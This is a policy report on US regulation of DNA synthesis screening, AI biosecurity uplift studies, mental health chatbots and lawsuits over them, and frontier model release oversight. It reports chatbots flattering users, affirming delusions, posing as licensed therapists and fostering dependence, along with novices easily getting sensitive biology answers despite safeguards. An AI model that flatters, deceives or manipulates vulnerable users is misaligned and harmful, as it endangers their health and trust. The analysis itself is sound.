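There were good technical reasons for caution, because a binding rule would have needed a definition of a dangerous sequence, and none existed. The advisory board itself had reported that scientists disagreed on how to recognise one. In 2010 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

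Buzbee's theory explains a different part of the delay. Several departments had some power over the problem, but none led on it. In 2021, Maryland legislators proposed certifying DNA companies. The state's technology trade group objected that the matter needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws, which is the kind of objection commons theory predicts. No such federal regulation existed, and the bill's backers withdrew it.

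California passed a narrower law in 2022 that required the state university system to write purchasing guidance favouring DNA companies with safeguards. It was probably the first public rule in the country to bind any buyers of synthetic DNA, though it applied only to that system's campuses.

### A framework, an order to replace it and a missed deadline

AI made DNA screening more urgent in Washington. In October 2022 Representative Anna Eshoo urged the national security adviser and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to address biosecurity risks from AI. Her letter is the earliest item about AI in the timeline in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

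The White House was the first public body to act. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework for screening DNA orders. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), released six months later, made screening a condition of federal research money. Life scientists who received that money were to buy DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them only from companies that attested to screening their orders and customers. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security were to supply technical specifications and stress tests, but Epstein and colleagues found that neither had done so when President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

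The framework's first stage was due to start on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed his own order on biological research, directing OSTP to replace the framework within 90 days. The order also set a deadline for a new policy on risky pathogen research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, promised researchers an update once the new framework was available.

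| Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write a framework for screening DNA orders (Biden's order) | April 27, 2024, a Saturday | Met on the next working day |
| Replace that framework (Trump's order) | August 3, 2025 | Missed by 15 months; new policy on November 5, 2026 |
| Replace the policy on risky pathogen research (Trump's order) | September 2, 2025 | Missed by about ten months; new policy in July 2026 |
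| Plan how to extend screening to research without federal money (Trump's order) | November 1, 2025 | The November 2026 policy still did not bind such research |

The July 2026 policy on pathogen research covers the laboratory stage and directs agencies to watch for dangers from AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would make it harder to follow.

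Commons theory explains the earlier delay much better than the one after May 2025. By then one named office had the president's instructions, a deadline and an existing text to revise, and both administrations had endorsed screening. Mehta and Hopkins say staff and budget cuts stalled biosecurity work at HHS. An office with a clear assignment can still be late if it lacks people or has other priorities.

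### What the 2026 policy requires

The new policy requires checks on the companies instead of relying on their assurances. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements. Researchers with federal life-science money must buy from "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must use screening software verified by NIST to check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

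A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The duties take effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board recommended a funding condition.

Several agencies still share the work. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide for research institutions, NIST verifies the software, while HHS and the Department of Agriculture keep the list of approved suppliers. Federal authorities such as the FBI receive reports of suspicious orders, and funding agencies impose penalties. Each agency now has a defined task, which was not the case under the 2010 guidance.

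Suppose a university team with a federal grant and a start-up with private investors order the same DNA. From October 2027 the university must use an approved supplier, while the start-up can buy from anyone. If both choose the same large supplier, it will probably screen both orders, because one system costs less to run than two. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

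王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Science*, reports several scientists' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, though he found some of its key wording unclear. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that pathogens can be altered without ordering DNA.

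### Bills that would choose a lead regulator

Only Congress can extend the screening duty to everyone who sells DNA. Mehta and Hopkins describe S. 3741 as the first bipartisan bill to require screening by private companies. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two, give Commerce a year to write the rules and have NIST test the screening software.

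Supporters of regulation have not always agreed on which agency should lead. A 2023 bill from Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey gave the task to HHS. In July 2025, *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggested that Congress could build on the statutes behind the select agent rules, which HHS and Agriculture enforce. HHS knows more about pathogens than Commerce does. Commerce has NIST and the export controls, but it also exists to promote American business.

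An open letter in June 2026 called on lawmakers to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The signatories may well be sincere, but a mandate would also help their companies. DNA companies that already screen have to compete with cheaper rivals that don't, and AI companies would get a safeguard that someone else has to run.

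Industry support removes the usual obstacle to regulation, yet neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. Mehta and Hopkins blame partisan conflict, disputes over jurisdiction and a Congress that passes very few laws. Buzbee's argument about regulators may therefore apply to congressional committees too.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Under it, companies should verify every customer and confirm that anyone ordering a dangerous sequence has a legitimate use for it, and both companies and users should keep records. Unlike the United States, the UK has not made screening a condition of research funding.

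In December 2025, the European Commission proposed the Biotech Act, which would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines that make it in the EU to screen all orders, including those from the private buyers whom American policy leaves out. Fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Member states would audit the companies, so enforcement could be uneven across the 27 governments. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

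### The rules that DNA companies wrote

The gene synthesis industry regulated itself while governments deliberated. In November 2009 a group of mostly German companies adopted a code of conduct, and two weeks later five larger companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The IGSC's protocol required members to compare every order with databases of dangerous sequences, have an expert review any match, and refuse suspicious orders. These were the first binding rules on DNA orders, though they applied only to companies that joined. HHS published its draft guidance eight days after the consortium's announcement.

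Earlier in 2009 the industry had nearly settled for weaker screening. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper system that left out the human expert and compared orders with a preselected list that they would keep updating. Critics said it would catch less than the methods many companies already used, and its backers dropped it within months. The economic pressure to leave out the expert remains, because the price of DNA keeps falling while the cost of an expert's time does not.

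Private rules can apply where governments have made none. China has no national screening policy, but BGI and other large Chinese suppliers have joined the IGSC. ISO, the international standards body, published a 2024 standard for making synthetic genes that covers screening. Like other ISO standards, it binds a company only if a law, contract or buyer requires it.

Smaller companies often can't afford their own screening systems. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, gives away screening software called the Common Mechanism. IBBIS also maps suppliers around the world and knows of more than 700. Only a small fraction of them have screening that an outsider can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Some of the others may screen without saying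 so.

Companies have also kept separate lists of dangerous sequences, so two suppliers can reach different decisions about the same order. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* recommends shared standards for this reason, and under the new US policy NIST will maintain a common list. Researchers at Microsoft and several partners reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software had missed some AI-designed sequences, and that its makers had since improved it.

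### The limits that AI developers set

AI companies have decided for themselves how much biology their models will explain. Several have safety frameworks that specify which abilities require stronger safeguards before release. Anthropic requires its "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and use them.

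On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards, including filters that block dangerous biological answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it did. One reason was a small trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored 63%.

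In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It also said it lacked definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies chose to be cautious when the evidence was unclear, but no American regulator set the thresholds or had to agree that a model had reached one. A less careful developer could have taken the same results as a reason to do nothing.

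The first public rule on this link took effect in the EU ten weeks after Anthropic's decision. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act's code of practice lists chemical and biological weapons among these risks.

### Models that specialise in biology

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to design new sequences. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats governing these tools as a separate problem from governing general-purpose models.

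The best-known safeguard is to leave dangerous data out of training. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, trained its model Evo 2 on DNA from across the living world but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model performed poorly on those viruses, as they had intended. The company EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and some toxins when it trained the public version of its protein model, ESM3. No law required either developer to do this, and the research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that only about 3% of some 375 biology models had any safeguards. Leaving out data gives weaker protection once a model is public, because the developer no longer controls how others train it.

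For a short time the federal government had a plan to monitor these models. Biden's AI order told developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. That threshold covered the largest version of ESM3, which used about 10^24. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump rescinded the order.

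Newer laws mostly don't cover specialised biology models. California's law on frontier models applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models, and the AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. A developer in the United States can therefore publish a specialised biology model without showing anyone what it can do.

### How much AI helps a novice

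Tests of knowledge show that models can give substantial help. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 difficult questions by virologists about solving laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 44%.

Novices also do much better with a model's help, at least when answering questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had only the internet with people who could also use chatbots. Those with chatbots were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The chatbots often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not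 using them well. Almost 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which is a reason to doubt that developers' own limits are enough.

Chatbots helped much less in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet either alone or with chatbots. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of recreating a virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The chatbot group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells compared with 55% of the others, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled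 the results, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

Sceptics have long argued that a lack of written information is not what stops people from making biological weapons. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's study of past weapons programmes, stresses the skills that scientists learn by working together for years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 injured nobody. On this view, a model's exam results are weak evidence of danger, and Anthropic's trial measured the quality of plans that nobody tried to carry out. The laboratory trial seems to support the sceptics.

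In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply that people exaggerate how much of this skill cannot be put into words. They think developers' tests have underestimated the danger as a result.

The laboratory trial was also too small to rule out a large effect on finishing the whole sequence. Even if ten people with chatbots had finished instead of four, about double the rate in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial used chatbots from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. The result is good evidence that those chatbots did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in a summer, but it doesn't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

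Novices may also be the wrong people to study. According to 王, Esvelt hopes that DNA screening will obstruct skilled people who act alone, and they already have much of the practical knowledge that beginners lack. OpenAI included 50 biologists with doctorates in an early test of GPT-4 in 2024. Access to the model raised the accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale. The increase was not statistically significant, but that model is now far out of date.

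DNA screening would be useful whichever side is right, because a skilled person and a novice with a chatbot may both need to order the same material. Gronvall supports it but calls it only one of many tools. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

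## Who is responsible when a chatbot acts as a therapist or companion?

AI developers decide what a chatbot does when someone says they want to die. American law has detailed rules for therapists, medical devices and patient records, but few apply to chatbots because most depend on what a company claims to sell or on whether a human professional is giving the care.

### One conversation, two legal descriptions

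A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the FDA infers that intention from evidence such as advertising, labels and the product's design. Software can be a device, but in 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its device rules against low-risk "wellness" products. In its guidance, the FDA classifies a claim to help people manage stress as a wellness claim and a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder as a medical one.

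Suppose that Leo, who has depression, uses two apps that run on the same model. One company advertises its app as a treatment for depression, and the other sells its app as a friendly companion for stressful days. Leo types the same message into both and gets the same answer. The first company needs FDA authorisation, supported by clinical evidence, before it can sell its app. The second probably needs neither. If Leo asks ChatGPT instead, he is using a product that OpenAI sells for many purposes, from cooking to coding.

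The FDA could argue that a company intends whatever use it designs for and profits from, even if its advertising never mentions illness. The agency's definition of intended use allows that argument, but a company's knowledge of how customers use its product is weak evidence of intent. Under a 2021 rule on approved devices, a company does not intend a new use merely because it knows that doctors have adopted one.

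A company can therefore avoid FDA review by making weaker claims about its product. Woebot Health instead spent years preparing for FDA review of a therapy chatbot that replied from human-written scripts. It closed the app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Woebot's former users could still turn to general chatbots that the FDA had never reviewed.

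### What the FDA asked its advisers

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how to judge mental health devices that use generative AI. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, which left out the chatbots that most people were already using for support.

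The FDA described an imaginary therapy device and asked how the committee's view would change as the device did more:

- A doctor prescribes it to adults with major depression who are not in therapy. Members thought this could widen access to care, but wanted trials that counted how often the device missed a crisis.
- People who already have a diagnosis buy it without a prescription. Members would consider this only for mild depression.
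- It diagnoses and treats depression by itself. Members thought current AI could not reliably detect suicidal intent or rule out other illnesses.
- It diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness. Members considered this the riskiest version for adults.
- Children and teenagers use it. Members wanted large paediatric trials and continuous supervision by a clinician, and were very uncomfortable with unsupervised use.

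A general chatbot that people use for support resembles the riskier versions on this list. Leo can use one without a diagnosis or a prescription, and nobody checks his age.

Some speakers challenged the distinction between wellness and medicine. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research non-profit, argued that the categories overlap because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Sneha Dave, of the patient group Generation Patient, wanted the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as medical devices. Thomas Hull, of the company Slingshot AI, replied that existing guidance was enough for low-risk products such as its own app, Ash, which repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them.

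Authorisation might also disadvantage patients. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, warned that a company could use FDA approval to shield itself when injured customers sued. Jacobson, the Dartmouth researcher behind the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought developers should bear most of the responsibility when their tool directly causes harm.

The committee can only advise. *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025), a client note from the law firm Sidley, described the FDA as just beginning to develop its framework. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on wellness products, mainly to give makers of wearable sensors more freedom. The agency could not have replaced the intended-use test there, because the test comes from the statute.

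### What the trials and surveys found

The committee heard conflicting accounts of the evidence. Jacobson reported strong improvements among people who used Therabot, which his team had trained on dialogues written by experts. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee at the same meeting that no high-quality evidence showed that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment.

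Jacobson's claim is based on *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. On a 27-point depression scale, depressed participants' scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it.

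That is a large difference for four weeks. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better, and the FDA's advisers wanted tougher comparisons. Staff also read participants' messages and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The trial is good evidence for a specially built chatbot under supervision, but much weaker evidence for Leo's companion app.

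In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), general models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time to messages from imaginary people with delusions, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms, compared with 93% for human therapists. One cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, which is especially dangerous when the user has a delusion. Developers have since released much newer models, which the study did not test.

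In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively. These figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not whether it made them better or worse. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a year, so any service that large will have many of them as users.

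In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount, so lonely people may have chosen to talk longer.

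Young people use chatbots as companions or for emotional support often enough for small risks to matter. The campaign group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) found that 13% of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93% found the advice helpful, though some may have found it helpful because it agreed with them.

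Suicide is too rare for a trial of a few hundred people to detect a change in the risk. Most public evidence about the worst outcomes therefore comes from lawsuits, where the families' lawyers choose which conversations to publish first.

### The FTC, the licensing boards and the privacy laws

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair conduct even when a company makes no medical claim. A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist is an obvious target for a deception case, and researchers told the FDA's committee that many chatbots make this claim. If a chatbot says it is a machine but encourages a user's delusion, the FTC would have to bring an unfairness case. It would need to prove that the chatbot caused substantial injury, that users could not reasonably have avoided it, and that the benefits to other users did not outweigh it.

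On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The agency wanted to know users' ages, how long they spent with the chatbots and how often minors had sexual conversations with them (Stocktwits, *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry*). It issued the orders under its power to study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing. Such studies can take years. One on social media and video companies began in December 2020 and produced its report in September 2024.

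A year later the FTC moved from studying to investigating. On September 30, 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that the agency had confirmed an investigation into several AI companies. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises television reports. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, then reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents and harm to consumers. The investigation covers much more than companion chatbots, so it may end without a rule on them.

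State licensing boards regulate the people who practise a profession. A board can suspend a therapist who gives dangerous advice, but a chatbot has no licence to suspend, and a company that calls its product an assistant will deny that it practises a profession. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

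Health privacy law also depends on who provides the care. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. If Leo tells his therapist about his drinking, HIPAA limits what the therapist may disclose, and federal courts usually cannot force the therapist to testify about it. Neither protection applies if he tells ChatGPT. The FTC can still penalize companies that break their privacy promises, as it did in 2023, when the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' data with advertisers. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that it misled them about who reads their conversations.

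### States write the first American rules

In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, argued that computers should not act as therapists. Concern about the current generation of chatbots became public in January 2023, when users of the companion app Replika complained to reporters about unwanted sexual messages. The following month Italy's data protection authority became the first public body to act when it ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing the danger to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It later fined the company €5 million, partly for weak age checks (Mills 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

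The Italian order applied to one company. Utah wrote the first American rule specifically for mental health chatbots. It took effect in May 2025, 28 months after the Replika complaints, and other states followed within months.

| State and date in force | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell users' identifiable health information | The state consumer protection agency can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
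| Nevada, July 2025 | Companies may not claim that an AI system can provide professional mental health care | The state can seek up to $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois, August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; they may use AI for administration and some support, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy | The state licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
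| New York, November 2025 | Companion chatbots must detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a human | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California, January 2026 | Companion companies must publish and follow a plan for conversations about suicide; for users they know are minors, they must prompt breaks every three hours and guard against sexual images | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

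Utah, Nevada and Illinois mostly regulate products that offer therapy, so a company can avoid these laws by claiming less about what its product does. After the Illinois law passed, the Associated Press found that the app Ash had blocked users in the state, while the app Earkick had stopped calling its chatbot a therapist. A company that makes a general assistant can argue that it never offered therapy.

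New York and California focused instead on the relationship between the chatbot and its user. California's definition covers a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, so a company can fall under the law even if its advertising never mentions friendship. OpenAI could find it harder to argue that ChatGPT falls outside this definition than outside the FDA's definition of a medical device.

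California's law also lets users sue, and Mills points out that they can do so without waiting for a regulator. This matters because several regulators in this field have waited to act. Connecticut has since passed its own law, SB 5. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also forbids manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged and lets users sue under the state's consumer protection act. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted child safety from the federal override it proposed, so states have more freedom here than on most AI subjects.

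Commons theory predicted slow action, which describes the first two years fairly well. It fits less well in 2025, when five states passed laws before any federal agency had set a rule. One explanation is that a governor who signs a law protecting the state's children can claim full credit, whatever other states do. The laws also followed well-publicised deaths, and they have overlapping provisions on suicide and on reminding users that a chatbot is a machine. Buzbee expected a crisis to produce this kind of duplication. Privacy, which attracted fewer headlines, got less attention in the later laws.

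### Speech or product: the Garcia and Raine cases

Families went to court before the states passed these laws. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her lawyers argued that the app was a badly designed and unreasonably dangerous product, that the company failed to warn parents, and that these defects caused her son's death.

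Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claim. Courts have long rejected suits that blame songs, films or video games for a death, because the threat of damages would discourage people from publishing. If a chatbot's words counted as speech in the same way, most of these cases would end before any company had to hand over documents.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's case continue. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She accepted, however, that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the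 ideas in the conversations. That distinction is hard to apply, since a chatbot's design affects users mainly through what it says.

A trial might have tested the distinction, but in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases. A settlement pays a family without deciding whether the company was liable, and one trial judge's early ruling does not bind other courts.

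Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversation. They rely partly on strict product liability, under which a company can be liable without having been careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

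Other families sued with similar claims, and in February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered twelve cases to proceed together. OpenAI supported the plan and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Having one judge can prevent contradictory rulings and repeated evidence, but the order also paused every case, including the Raines', until the court system assigned one. The families who asked for coordination blame the chatbot's memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability and tendency to affirm whatever the user feels. Their lawyers acknowledged that appeal courts had said very little about chatbots.

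By December 2026 the group of lawsuits against OpenAI had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026). Whether OpenAI is liable remained an open question, as did the free speech defence. Lawyers were still disputing that defence in October in a federal case over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

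State attorneys general have sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits with the same lawyers and much of the same text. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

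A deception claim avoids two of the families' problems. The First Amendment gives little protection to false advertising, and a state can often win penalties for a misleading statement without proving that it caused a particular death. But a company can respond by promising less, which also limits the FTC.

### What the companies changed

The companies changed their products while these cases were pending, often within days of a new suit.

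| What had just happened | What the company did |
|---|---|
| Garcia sued Character Technologies on October 22, 2024 | On the same day it announced new safety features, including prompts that direct users to a suicide hotline |
| Two more families sued it in Texas in December 2024 | Within days it announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers |
| The Raines sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025 | A week later it announced parental controls, which it launched on September 29 |
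| The FTC sent its orders, and more families sued Character Technologies, in September 2025 | On October 29 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but the companies were under other pressure too. Meta and OpenAI announced new limits on conversations about suicide in the week before the FTC's orders, according to Stocktwits, and Meta was also facing criticism over a Reuters investigation of its chatbots' behaviour with children.

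These changes reach users in every state, including the many with no chatbot law, but some are easy to avoid. OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the teenager can unlink them, though the parent gets a notice. In January 2026 OpenAI also began estimating users' ages from their behaviour, because teenagers can lie about their birthdays. Character Technologies' ban on open-ended chats for minors goes further than the California and New York laws, which don't stop children from using companion chatbots.

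A company can also loosen its own limits. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health and would now relax the restrictions in most cases. He said that new tools had reduced the serious risks. OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to impose the restrictions or to relax them.

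## Who decides whether a highly capable model is released?

No federal body in the United States has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its developer releases it. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs the FDA's permission, but OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release far more capable models. They follow safety frameworks that they wrote and can change. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two released models offline, although no law on AI releases specified when it should do so.

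### What the government's testers can do

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. It signed the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and other leading American developers have since promised to submit models before release. The agreements give CAISI early access to models and let it report its findings to the developers, but they don't let it require a developer to submit a model, delay a release or fix a problem. The administration has not disclosed the agreements' details, so outsiders cannot easily check whether companies have kept them.

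President Trump's June 2026 order added a second voluntary scheme, which gives the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model, and the government gets the model before other "trusted partners" do. The NSA's classified benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology might never be covered.

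The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August and kept the details private. Only companies that choose to take part will see them, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The framework's threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A month later, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The White House had still not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

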